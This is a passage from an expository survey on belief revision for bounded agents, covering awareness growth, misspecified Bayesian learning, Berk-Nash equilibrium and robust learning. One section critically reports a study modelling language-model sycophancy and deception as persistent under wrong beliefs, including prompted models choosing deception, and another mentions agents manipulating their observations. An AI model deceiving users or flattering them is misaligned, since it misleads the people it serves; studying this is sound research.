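The theory does not determine how much credence the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting credences either. That is a fair defence, but the gardener's decision whether to buy a net depends mainly on how much credence the new possibility gets.

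### When the new possibility favours an old one

Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for the restricted cases its advocates have in mind, but deny that rationality requires it in general. In one of their examples, your partner says she will be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house that evening and conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you.

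Suppose you had given an affair a credence of 0.9 and an ordinary friendly visit 0.1. If you now give party planning 0.5, the old explanations fall to 0.45 and 0.05, still in a ratio of nine to one. But people who are planning a party are also just friends, so your credence that they are just friends rises from 0.1 to 0.55, above your credence in an affair. This change is sensible, but a rule that fixes the ratio between any two old hypotheses would forbid it, because you had already considered both "affair" and "just friends".

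Steele and Stefánsson consider a weaker rule called Awareness Rigidity. It keeps the agent's old credences unchanged only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. In the example, your credence in an affair, given that nobody is planning a party, is still 0.9. They leave open whether this rule always holds for expansion, but argue that it fails for refinement. Splitting states adds no possibilities outside the old list, so the rule would require every old credence to stay the same.

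In their counterexample, you think the film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that its language may be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you know that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose your credence in easy language is 0.8, and your credence in a thriller is 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Your overall credence in a thriller then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

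Steele and Stefánsson argue that you couldn't have concluded from what you knew about the owner that the genre would be thriller, because you lacked the idea of language difficulty, which connects the two. This is their reply to a defender who might say that you should have expected a thriller all along. A defender could also say that the new distinction changes the meaning of "thriller", so the rule doesn't apply to it. But if every discovery changed the meaning of every old hypothesis, the rule would never apply to anything.

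A more promising defence divides the change into two steps. First your awareness grows while the old ratios stay fixed, and then you learn something that can change them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops such a theory, in which reverse Bayesianism is the special case where the second step has no effect. It notes that an agent may take in further information before anyone can measure their new beliefs. The theory fits the gardener if her neighbour mentions pigeons and also reports seeing one among the lettuces. It fits the film less well, because you receive no news about the owner or the programme. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second step would then be a spontaneous change with no evident cause. The theory is also hard to test unless we can say independently what the agent learned.

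### Two discoveries with the same form

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani describes two cases in which an agent starts with matching credences but should revise them differently.

In one case, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and give a credence of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have considered, so you also give 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 each to the coin landing heads, landing tails and landing with a lion face up. Then you realise that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

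If the new possibility gets 0.2 in both cases, the natural results are:

| Singer in the shower | Credence | Coin | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.4 | Lion | 0.3 |
| Other tenant | 0.2 | Stonehenge | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 |

The landlord and Bob should remain equally likely, but heads should become more likely than a lion. A rule that fixed all the old ratios between credences would be absurd in both cases. For example, "Bob" and "a tenant" began with equal credences, so the rule would keep them equal and leave no credence for another tenant.

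Mahtani concludes that the old credences do not contain everything that matters to how they should change. She asks how surprised you would be if the singer turned out to be another tenant. You would be only mildly surprised on a first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, but astonished in a small flat where you had often visited two close friends. You had not consciously considered another tenant in either place, so the difference must come from an attitude you already had. She argues that such dispositions help determine how your credences should change.

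Karni and Vierø's theory can reproduce both answers if we treat the coin case as a refinement of "heads or tails" and the singer case as an expansion of "landlord or Bob". But we can make this choice only because we know that a fair coin lands tails half the time, whatever is engraved on it. The listed credences don't include that knowledge, so Mahtani's objection still holds.

Her account works best for possibilities that someone has overlooked but could easily recognise. She does not claim to explain radically new concepts. It is hard to believe, for example, that nineteenth-century physicists had a hidden attitude to special relativity. She also does not offer a rule for turning dispositions into new credences.

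### Testing the rule with an urn

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep the old ratios. The 344 participants, in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe, watched 20 draws with replacement from an urn. The urn contained 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, but participants did not know the numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize and were paid under a scheme designed to reward honest answers.

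The experimenters then brought out a hidden second urn. It held 15 balls, worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. They showed participants one ball, emptied the second urn into the first, and asked for new estimates. They had told 151 participants that the original urn contained only two prizes and had warned the other 193 that new balls might be added.

Nobody touched the old balls, so a rational participant had no reason to change the ratio between the old prizes. The true share of 80-token balls fell from 40 to 32 percent, and the share of 190-token balls fell from 60 to 48 percent. Participants lowered their estimates by amounts close to these true declines, on average 8 to 10 percentage points for the smaller prize and 11 to 14 for the larger.

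The ratio of the two estimates changed very little on average. Of the four groups, only the one that had been warned and then saw a high prize showed a statistically significant shift. In that group, 61 people moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, mostly by small amounts. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no change over a change by a factor of about 7 to 16.

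These results are about averages. Only 68 of the 343 participants with usable ratios kept their ratio exactly constant. The experiment supports the claim that people do not depart from the rule in a consistent direction, but not the claim that each person follows it.

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023), in conference slides titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, also report an experiment in which new outcomes were less surprising. In it, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After each draw, they estimated the share of every colour they had seen and of all other colours combined. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between their estimates for the old ones again did not change reliably after correction for the number of tests. But the evidence was weaker, with some Bayes factors as low as 1.5 to 1. Many students also left their estimates unchanged,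 perhaps because a button let them re-enter their previous answers.

Both experiments used conditions that suited the rule, because the new balls or colours had no bearing on the proportions of the old ones, so they do not test Steele and Stefánsson's examples. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, found a different kind of limit. People who knew that the whole process might have changed eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one.

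### Revising values as well as beliefs

Discoveries can affect what an agent wants. Savage's theory fixes the lists of states and outcomes in advance, even for a small world. Dietrich allows both lists to be refined or expanded, and allows these changes to be reversed when the agent loses awareness. He proves that six conditions on preferences hold exactly when the agent maximizes expected utility at every stage and revises its attitudes according to certain rules. If awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

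One rule concerns the utilities of outcomes that survive the change:

new utility = a × old utility + b,

where a is positive and both a and b are the same for every surviving outcome. Suppose a traveller gives a night on a bench a utility of 0, a hostel 1 and a hotel 3, and then discovers that she could camp. Her new utilities for the old options could be 2, 4 and 8, because the step from hostel to hotel is still twice the step from bench to hostel. They could not be 2, 4 and 5. Before and after the discovery, she is indifferent between the hostel and a lottery with a one-third chance of the hotel and a two-thirds chance of the bench.

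The other main rule is that the probabilities of all surviving states change by the same factor, as in reverse Bayesianism. (A further rule requires enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, to have probabilities that never change.) Karni and Vierø's agent can keep its old utilities throughout, but Dietrich finds that in his more general setting, no choice of scales always preserves them.

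His rules apply only to states and outcomes that the discovery leaves unchanged. If the traveller learns that hotels may be quiet or noisy, the outcome "hotel" splits and its old utility no longer restricts the new ones. If only two outcomes remain unchanged, she must preserve only their order. In the film example, every old state splits, so his rule for probabilities allows any change in your credence in a thriller. The rule avoids that counterexample because it is weaker than Karni and Vierø's rule for refinement. The coin example is still a problem, because the result depends on whether we describe the old state as "tails" or "lion".

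### Leaving room for something else

An agent could try to prepare for surprises by including "something else" in its model. The philosopher Abner Shimony advocated such a catch-all hypothesis as early as 1970. If the gardener had begun with credences of 0.72 for slugs, 0.18 for caterpillars and 0.1 for something else, discovering pigeons would only have split the last category, and her other credences could have stayed the same.

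But Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. To update on finding a feather, the gardener must know how likely a feather would be if the culprit were something she had never thought of. She can't work this out, because that hypothesis is defined only by what it excludes.

Steele and Stefánsson go further and doubt that an agent can make sense of "everything else" without access to the full set of possibilities. They concede that this argument may rule out too much, since people have credences in many things they can't describe precisely. Their objection to including a catch-all in every model is more secure, because nobody has shown that a rational agent must have one, even if some agents do.

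Past surprises can provide a probability for the next one. An agent drawing coloured marbles can describe the next marble as "a colour I have seen" or "a new colour" without being able to name the new colour. In one simple rule, after n draws,

P(new colour) = θ / (n + θ), and P(old colour) = (times seen) / (n + θ),

where θ is a positive number that reflects how many surprises the agent expects. With θ = 2, an agent that has seen 12 red marbles and 6 blue ones gives red 12/20, blue 6/20 and a new colour 2/20. If the next marble is green, red falls to 12/21 and blue to 6/21, so their ratio remains two to one. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to sampling of this kind, where it means that finding a new object leaves the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged.

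This rule assumes that surprises will occur at roughly the rate θ implies and that each draw comes from the same source. These assumptions are reasonable for marbles, but much less so for the next pandemic or scientific theory.

Karni and Vierø extended their own theory in 2017 to agents that know their awareness is limited. As Becker and colleagues explain, the agent's list of consequences includes one that stands for anything it cannot describe. A student choosing between two graduate schools, for instance, may foresee jobs in research and teaching but suspect that there are others. When she discovers jobs in the private sector, the ratios between her credences in the old describable states stay fixed. Her credence in further unknown jobs can fall, because there is one fewer kind to find, or rise, because she has just learned how incomplete her list was.

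Such an agent also needs a utility for the unknown consequence, x. Suppose the student values a research job at 1 and a teaching job at 0. At school A, she gives research a credence of 0.5, teaching 0.4 and x 0.1. At school B, she gives research 0.4 and teaching 0.6. School A is worth 0.5 + 0.1 × u(x) and school B is worth 0.4, so she should choose A exactly when u(x) is greater than −1. An observer could learn something about her hopes or fears from this choice. But she cannot work out u(x) by imagining x. She could use the average value of past surprises, but only if she expects future ones to resemble them.

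In the urn experiment, people rarely assigned any probability to unknown outcomes. Before the second urn appeared, 182 of the 193 participants who had been warned gave estimates that added up to exactly 100 percent. Yet the warned participants asked for about 135 to 138 tokens to sell their right to a draw, while the unwarned participants asked for about 110. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear. They add that the difference may not measure hope, because people tend to ask higher selling prices when a prospect is more uncertain. In the marble experiment, which explicitly asked about other colours, about a third of the students still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws.

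### Carrying values into a new model

Neither a catch-all nor Dietrich's rules will help an agent whose old outcomes all disappear. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers use classical physics to define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

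Defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations could avoid the problem, because observations stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because such an agent may manipulate what it observes, as the agent with the delusion box does. He instead looks for a systematic way to translate utilities from the old model to the new one.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model specifies how probable every next state is, given the current state and the agent's act, and how probable every observation is in each state. The acts and observations are the same in both models. The translation has four steps:

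1. Choose a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state it might correspond to. Choose a second map that does the same from old states to new ones.
2. Test the maps on the agent's acts. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an act there, and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Then do the same starting from the old model.
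3. Test whether corresponding states lead to the same observations.
4. Add up all the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.

(The paper's formula for the third step multiplies matrices whose sizes don't match, but its description in words is consistent.) The utility of a new state t is then the average utility of the old states to which it corresponds:

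u_new(t) = Σ φ(s | t) × u_old(s), summing over all old states s.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. The best result of ten runs was approximately:

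| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the agent should go to the new right end, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the second square. The agent should then go to the new second square, but the middle square is worth half as much. The map has no exact counterpart for the middle square, so it represents a vague match as if it were uncertainty about a fact.

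Even the original goal has more than one possible meaning. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square in the old model but are different squares in the new one, and de Blanc admits that the second reading might be defensible, if only barely. Nothing in the old utility function favours the right end, but his method chooses it because of the agent's observations.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it becomes impractical for large models. The program also found several solutions, depending on where it started. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, the models divide time differently, or their states are continuous.

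A deeper weakness is that the method matches states by what they predict, which may have little to do with why anyone valued them. If two new variables predict the old observations equally well, the method has no basis for preferring the one people care about. It must also match every new state to some mixture of old ones, so it always produces an answer. An agent built to please a household spirit would get a utility function for a world without spirits, with no indication that its original goal rested on a mistake.

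## What happens when an agent learns but none of its hypotheses is true?

An agent can add a missing possibility only after it notices that something is missing. Until then it learns with the hypotheses it has, all of which may be false. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. Many proofs that Bayesian learning works depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, but an agent much smaller than its world can seldom safely assume it.

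### What Bayes' rule still guarantees

One guarantee that holds without realizability concerns log loss, a way of scoring forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses ln(1/p), about 0.1 for a forecast of 90 percent and 2.3 for 10 percent. Probabilities of successive events multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total loss over a sequence of events x is ln(1/P(x)).

Suppose an agent starts with a prior weight π(h) on each hypothesis h and forecasts with the weighted average of them all. The probability it gives to the sequence x is

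M(x) = Σ π(k) × k(x) ≥ π(h) × h(x), summing over all hypotheses k,

because the sum contains h's own term and no term is negative. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

ln(1/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/h(x)) + ln(1/π(h)).

The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most the natural logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the agent's total loss is at most about 6.9 higher than that of the best hypothesis, even after a million forecasts.

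The proof does not assume that any hypothesis is true. MIRI compares the hypotheses to experts. The agent shifts its trust towards those that have forecast better than it has, and ends up copying the best one before its total error is much larger than that one's. AIXI has this guarantee relative to every predictor that a computer could run, even if no computer could simulate the world. But the known results about how well AIXI acts, rather than predicts, do assume realizability, meaning that one of its hypotheses is true.

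### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

The bound compares the agent only with its own hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time, and starts with a credence of one half in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so

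log odds = 0.405 × (heads − tails).

After 10,000 tosses, the difference between the number of heads and tails has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The log odds are therefore typically about 40 from zero, or odds of about 4 × 10^17 to one in favour of a false hypothesis. The agent has a 91 percent chance of being more than 99 percent sure of one hypothesis or the other.

More evidence doesn't settle the agent's beliefs, because the difference between the numbers of heads and tails is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1. Each return brings the agent back to even odds, and it sometimes then becomes nearly certain of the hypothesis it had rejected. The average time between returns is infinite, so the agent may hold one false belief with great confidence for a very long time.

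The log-loss bound still holds, so the agent's total loss is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69, above that of the better of its two hypotheses. But each hypothesis loses about 0.02 more per toss than a forecast of one half would, or about 200 over 10,000 tosses, and the agent loses nearly as much. When it is sure of the 60 percent hypothesis, it will pay up to 60 pence for a bet worth 50. If it had kept its original credences, it would have forecast one half, the true chance, on every toss.

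MIRI lists several failures besides endless oscillation that can occur without realizability. An agent's probabilities may not match the frequencies of events, its estimate of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misjudge causes or quantities it cannot observe. Misjudging unobservable quantities matters if the agent cares about them, as it might about a friend's happiness.

### Where beliefs settle when one hypothesis fits best

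The coin is a special case because both hypotheses are equally wrong. For the general case, the statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and certain technical conditions hold, the agent's credence will concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. A hypothesis's divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from forecasting with it instead of the true probabilities.

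After t observations, the log odds between two hypotheses are roughly t times the difference between their divergences, so even a small difference eventually leads the agent to strongly favour one of them. If the agent's hypotheses about the fair coin are 40 and 70 percent, their divergences are 0.020 and 0.087. After 1,000 tosses the log odds favour 40 percent by about 67, and the agent eventually stops switching between the two. Laskey's searching agent with full memory follows the same pattern. If several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, the theorem doesn't determine how the agent divides its credence among them.

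### When acts produce the evidence

A coin lands as it would have landed whatever the agent believes. In many decisions, the agent's acts affect what it observes, so its beliefs influence the evidence that shapes them. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, published in *Econometrica* in 2016, extended Berk's idea to this situation. For a single agent with no private information, a Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of a strategy, which gives each act x a probability σ(x), and a belief that together meet two conditions:

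- Every act the agent uses has the highest expected utility under its belief.
- The belief gives credence only to hypotheses that minimize Σ σ(x) × K(θ, x), where K(θ, x) is the divergence between the true consequences of x and those that θ predicts.

Because of the weights σ(x), which hypothesis fits best depends on the agent's behaviour. An act it never takes has a weight of zero, so no evidence restricts what it believes about that act. If several agents interact, each must meet both conditions, given what the others do. Replacing the second condition with correct beliefs gives the usual Nash equilibrium.

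The main example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so she earns 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. She believes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, plus noise. The line with a = 42 and b = 4 would match average sales exactly at both prices, but she considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5.

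If she always charged 2, the best fit would be a = 40 and b = 3. This correctly predicts 34 sales at the low price but also predicts 10 sales at the high one, which would earn 100, so she would want to raise her price. If she always charged 10, every best-fitting line would correctly predict 2 sales there and between 26.8 and 30 at the low price, so she would want to lower it. Neither price can be her settled choice. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3:

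| | Price 2 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True average sales | 34 | 2 |
| Sales she expects | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| True average revenue | 68 | 20 |
| Revenue she expects | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Her belief makes her indifferent between the prices, although one actually earns more than three times as much as the other. She is wrong about the revenue from both, but much closer for the price she usually charges. Her average revenue over all occasions is 66.7, as she expects, because the best-fitting slope is the one for which expected and actual revenue agree overall. She could therefore check her total revenue every year without finding anything wrong. She would discover the error only if she compared expected and actual revenue at each price separately and was willing to consider a line outside her range.

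She loses only 1.3 per occasion from the mistake. Other false models can lead to larger losses, or to none. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive income tax but doesn't realise that the marginal rate rises with income. Suppose the tax on an income of z thousand is z²/200 thousand, and the effort of aiming for an income of x thousand is as bad for the worker as losing x²/200 thousand. Aiming for 50 is best. A worker who thinks of the tax as a single percentage of income learns the average rate, which is half the marginal rate. This worker aims for about 67 and ends up 2.8 thousand worse off, counting the effort. Another worker thinks of the tax as a fixed amount plus a constant percentage of income. This model is also false, but if chance variations in income follow a bell curve, the worker learns the right marginal rate at their own income. That rate is all they need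 to know about the tax to choose well, so they aim for exactly 50.

In another of their examples, an instructor praises or criticizes students after a first performance and then sees a second. The two performances are independent, so a very good one is usually followed by a worse one and a very bad one by a better one, whatever the instructor says. The instructor overlooks this and attributes the change to the praise or criticism. The instructor also incurs a penalty for insincere feedback, which grows with the performance's distance from the average. If the penalty is 1.81 per standard deviation, the instructor ends up criticizing everyone who scores less than one standard deviation above average, which is 84 percent of students, though only half are below average. Criticizing more people doesn't correct the error, because criticized students still improve on average.

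Esponda and Pouzo proved that a Berk–Nash equilibrium always exists when the numbers of acts and consequences are finite and the agent's hypotheses meet mild conditions. They also proved that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. But their behaviour may never settle down. When several agents learn about one another, it is hard even to find hypotheses that could all be true. This is called the grain-of-truth problem.

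### Epistemic traps in AI systems

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It argues that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and deception can be rational responses to a misspecified world model, so changing the rewards may not remove them.

In their model of sycophancy, an assistant can agree with a user's false belief or correct it. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The assistant assumes that these probabilities add up to one, so it has a single unknown, θ, which is how often agreement wins approval. If it agrees on a fraction π of occasions, the best-fitting value is

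θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H).

It agrees if θ is above one half and corrects the user if θ is below one half.

Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreements and 90 percent of corrections. An assistant that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, infers that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and keeps agreeing. One that always corrects users learns that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting them. Both habits persist, although correcting wins much more approval. If users instead approve of 20 percent of agreements and 40 percent of corrections, each habit makes the other look better, and the assistant alternates. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist if and only if the approval rate for corrections, p_H, is above one half and the rate for agreements, p_S, is below it. With a correct model, p_H would only need to be higher than p_S.

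An experiment tested this on six language models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. In each round, a user made a false statement, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. Each response had a fixed probability of scoring 1 rather than 0. The experiment covered 100 combinations of these probabilities, with 10 runs of 50 rounds for each. The models had access only to their last ten choices and scores. They reliably corrected the user in the region the theory predicts. Results varied widely between runs when both responses usually scored 1, and the models switched responses most often when both usually scored 0.

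These results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler one. A learner that repeats a choice after a success and changes it after a failure will tend to stick when both acts usually succeed and alternate when both usually fail. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether the models assumed that the two approval rates sum to one, the assumption that makes their agent misspecified. They also claim that the experiments rule out explanations based on correct world models, but a learner with a correct model that sees only ten results can easily misjudge which act is better. And the models' weights never changed, so the experiments did not directly test the training from human feedback that the theory is meant to explain.

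The theory also covers deception, using an agent that can choose a safe act worth 10 or a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is caught. Deception is worthwhile only if the risk of being caught is below 0.45. An agent that cannot believe the risk is above 0.1 will therefore keep deceiving however often it is caught, while one that cannot believe the risk is below 0.9 will always be honest. If an agent's beliefs can fall on either side of 0.45, it never learns how risky deception is while it is honest, so evidence will not correct it if it becomes too optimistic. This problem can arise even when the true risk is among the agent's hypotheses, because the agent never tests it.

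The experiment on deception is weak support for this account, because the prompts dictated the beliefs. One prompt told the model that it believed the risk was below 10 percent and would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". With this prompt, models chose deception almost every time, even when they were certain to be caught. Models told to regard the risk as above 90 percent, and safety as their highest priority, almost never did. The results show that the models acted on the beliefs they were told to have, but not that they hold such beliefs without such prompts.

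Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should build AI systems that cannot represent dangerously optimistic beliefs. This works in their model, but the pessimistic agent cannot learn that a risk is low even when it is zero, and a designer must know in advance which beliefs would be dangerous.

### Learning more cautiously

Another response is to let evidence change beliefs less. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied a version of Bayes' rule with an exponent η, called the learning rate:

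new weight of θ ∝ (old weight of θ) × P(data | θ)^η,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the agent learns nothing.

One simulation tests what happens when a model gets the main pattern right but is wrong about the noise. The average of y is zero whatever the value of x. Half the data points lie exactly at x = 0, y = 0, and the rest are scattered around the flat line. The agent considers polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise is the same everywhere. The flat line is one of these polynomials, and with the right overall noise level it has the smallest divergence from the true distribution.

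After 100 data points, ordinary Bayesian learning produced a wavy curve that predicted poorly, although Berk's theorem suggests that the agent should settle on the flat line. The points at zero caused this, even though they lie exactly on the right line. Without them, the method worked well. In similar simulations with 50 or 100 possible predictors, of which only four mattered, ordinary Bayesian learning eventually recovered. It took longer with 100 than with 50, which suggests that it might never recover with infinitely many, though Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this. The theorems that extend Berk's result to such large models need stronger conditions than the corresponding theorems for true models.

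The log-loss bound helps explain the failure. A blend of many complicated curves can make confident predictions near zero and uncertain ones elsewhere, which no single hypothesis in the set can do. Its log loss is therefore very good, better than the flat line's. But the agent predicts y using the average of those curves, and that average is worse than the flat line. Someone who cares only about log loss has no reason to change the ordinary rule.

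Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate, η, from the data. It tries 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it forecasts each data point from the earlier ones and records the average loss of the individual hypotheses, weighted by their current credences. It uses this average instead of the loss of the blended forecast, so any extra accuracy from blending doesn't improve the score. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than the ordinary rule.

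SafeBayes also requires more computation, since the agent must track 25 sets of beliefs. The proof that it converges on the best hypothesis assumes a limit on how much any two hypotheses can disagree about an observation, and it applies to an average of the agent's beliefs over time instead of its latest beliefs. Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose their example to cause trouble, and they leave open how often such failures occur with real data.

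A lower learning rate would help the agent with the coin for a while. With η = 0.01, each toss moves the log odds by only 0.004, so after 10,000 tosses they are typically about 0.4 from zero. The agent's credences are then around 60 and 40 percent, and its forecast for heads is 52 or 48 percent. But after 100 million tosses it would again be nearly certain of a false hypothesis. SafeBayes would not reliably find a low rate here. It is designed to find the best single hypothesis, but in this case only a blend of the two is right. Because the two hypotheses do equally badly on average, its usual score does not systematically favor one rate over another.

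### Continuing to adapt

An agent can keep revising its model indefinitely instead of settling on one hypothesis. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the reason for doing this the big world hypothesis. If the world is much bigger than the agent, the agent may be unable to represent the best fixed solution, and can do better by continually adjusting an approximate solution to recent experience.

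Suppose a bridge is closed on 10 percent of days in one half of the year and 40 percent in the other, but couriers' models don't include seasons. A courier who averages all past days will settle on 25 percent, which is always wrong by 15 percentage points. Another courier moves the estimate 5 percent of the way towards 1 after each closure and 5 percent of the way towards 0 after each open day. This estimate is noisy and takes time to adjust when the season changes, but its average squared error is about 0.009, compared with 0.0225 for the long-run average. If the closure rate were constant at 25 percent, the second courier's average squared error would still be about 0.005, while the first's would shrink towards zero.

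In this example the courier could add seasons to the model. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, look for a setting in which no increase in size would let the agent stop learning. They place the agent inside a world like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. Such a world can carry out any computation. The agent is an embedded automaton, a finite region of the world with inputs, outputs, an internal state and a rule for updating that state. They prove that if the automaton's inputs include everything outside it that affects its internal state, it behaves like an ordinary learning agent that sees only part of its environment. Because its internal state is finite, it can never produce every pattern of behaviour.

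They then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past),

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past ones. If the agent always does the same thing, both numbers are small. If its behaviour is random, both are large. Interactivity is high only when future behaviour is complex but past behaviour makes it predictable.

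Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity has upper and lower limits that depend on its capacity. No computer can calculate K in general, so they also define a practical score, which is the difference between the prediction errors of a frozen copy of the agent's predictor and those of the predictor as it keeps learning. They prove that an agent maximizing this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

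The second theorem depends heavily on the choice of goal. If the predictor stops learning, it makes the same errors as the frozen copy, so its score is zero by definition. The theorem doesn't show that an agent trying to deliver parcels, or to earn any other ordinary reward, must keep learning forever. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity can also learn other kinds of behaviour.

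In one experiment, an agent saw only its own actions and had to keep making them complex but learnable, a property called interactivity. The experiment compared two kinds of neural network for choosing the actions. A deep linear network has several layers but can compute only a linear function of its input. A ReLU network replaces negative values with zero between layers, which lets it compute far more complicated functions. The linear network kept up its interactivity by producing a gradually changing wave, while the ReLU network's performance collapsed, so the network that could represent more was worse at continuing to learn. Making the linear network deeper raised its interactivity a great deal, and making it wider raised it slightly. This is one artificial task without an outside environment, but it suggests that an agent can't rely on greater capacity alone to keep adapting.

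### Preparing for the worst case

An agent can also use hypotheses that claim less. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be a set of environments instead of a single one. Such a hypothesis can be true even if it leaves many details unspecified. For a given set E, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

choose the policy π that maximizes min V(π, e), taking the minimum over all environments e in E,

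where V(π, e) is the expected utility of following π in e. If the agent has several such hypotheses, it can weight their worst cases by its credences in them.

Suppose the agent with the coin believes only that the probability of heads is between 40 and 60 percent and may vary from toss to toss. This belief is true of a fair coin. The agent will pay at most 40 pence for a bet that pays £1 on heads, and at most 40 pence for the same bet on tails, so unlike the Bayesian agent, it never overpays. But it also turns down bets at 45 pence that would earn 5 pence on average.

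Such caution can make the courier's trips longer. Suppose the courier believes only that the bridge is closed on between 10 and 40 percent of days. In the worst case, the bridge takes about 51 minutes on average and the detour about 43, so the courier takes the detour. If the true rate is 20 percent, as in the original table, the detour adds an average of 5 minutes per trip. A narrower range would avoid this delay but would be more likely to exclude the true rate.

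An agent can reduce this loss by learning which of several sets describes its environment. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied repeated choices among options whose results may vary in any way that a fixed but unknown set allows. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the right set. For certain families of hypotheses, she proved an upper limit on regret that grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The agent still needs at least one hypothesis broad enough to include the truth, and low regret means only that it does about as well as the best worst-case guarantee. A courier who correctly learns that closures range from 10 to 40 percent has no regret in this sense, but still loses 5 minutes on every trip.

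## What should an agent believe about consequences it has not worked out?

An agent can have the right hypothesis and still not know what to expect, because it hasn't worked out what the hypothesis implies. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic has all the information needed to decide whether 1,000,003 is prime. Checking that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it is easy, but trying the other 165 primes below 1,000 takes a while. About one number in 14 near a million is prime, and the share rises to about 27 percent among numbers that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide. A credence of 0.27 therefore seems sensible for someone who hasn't tried the larger primes.

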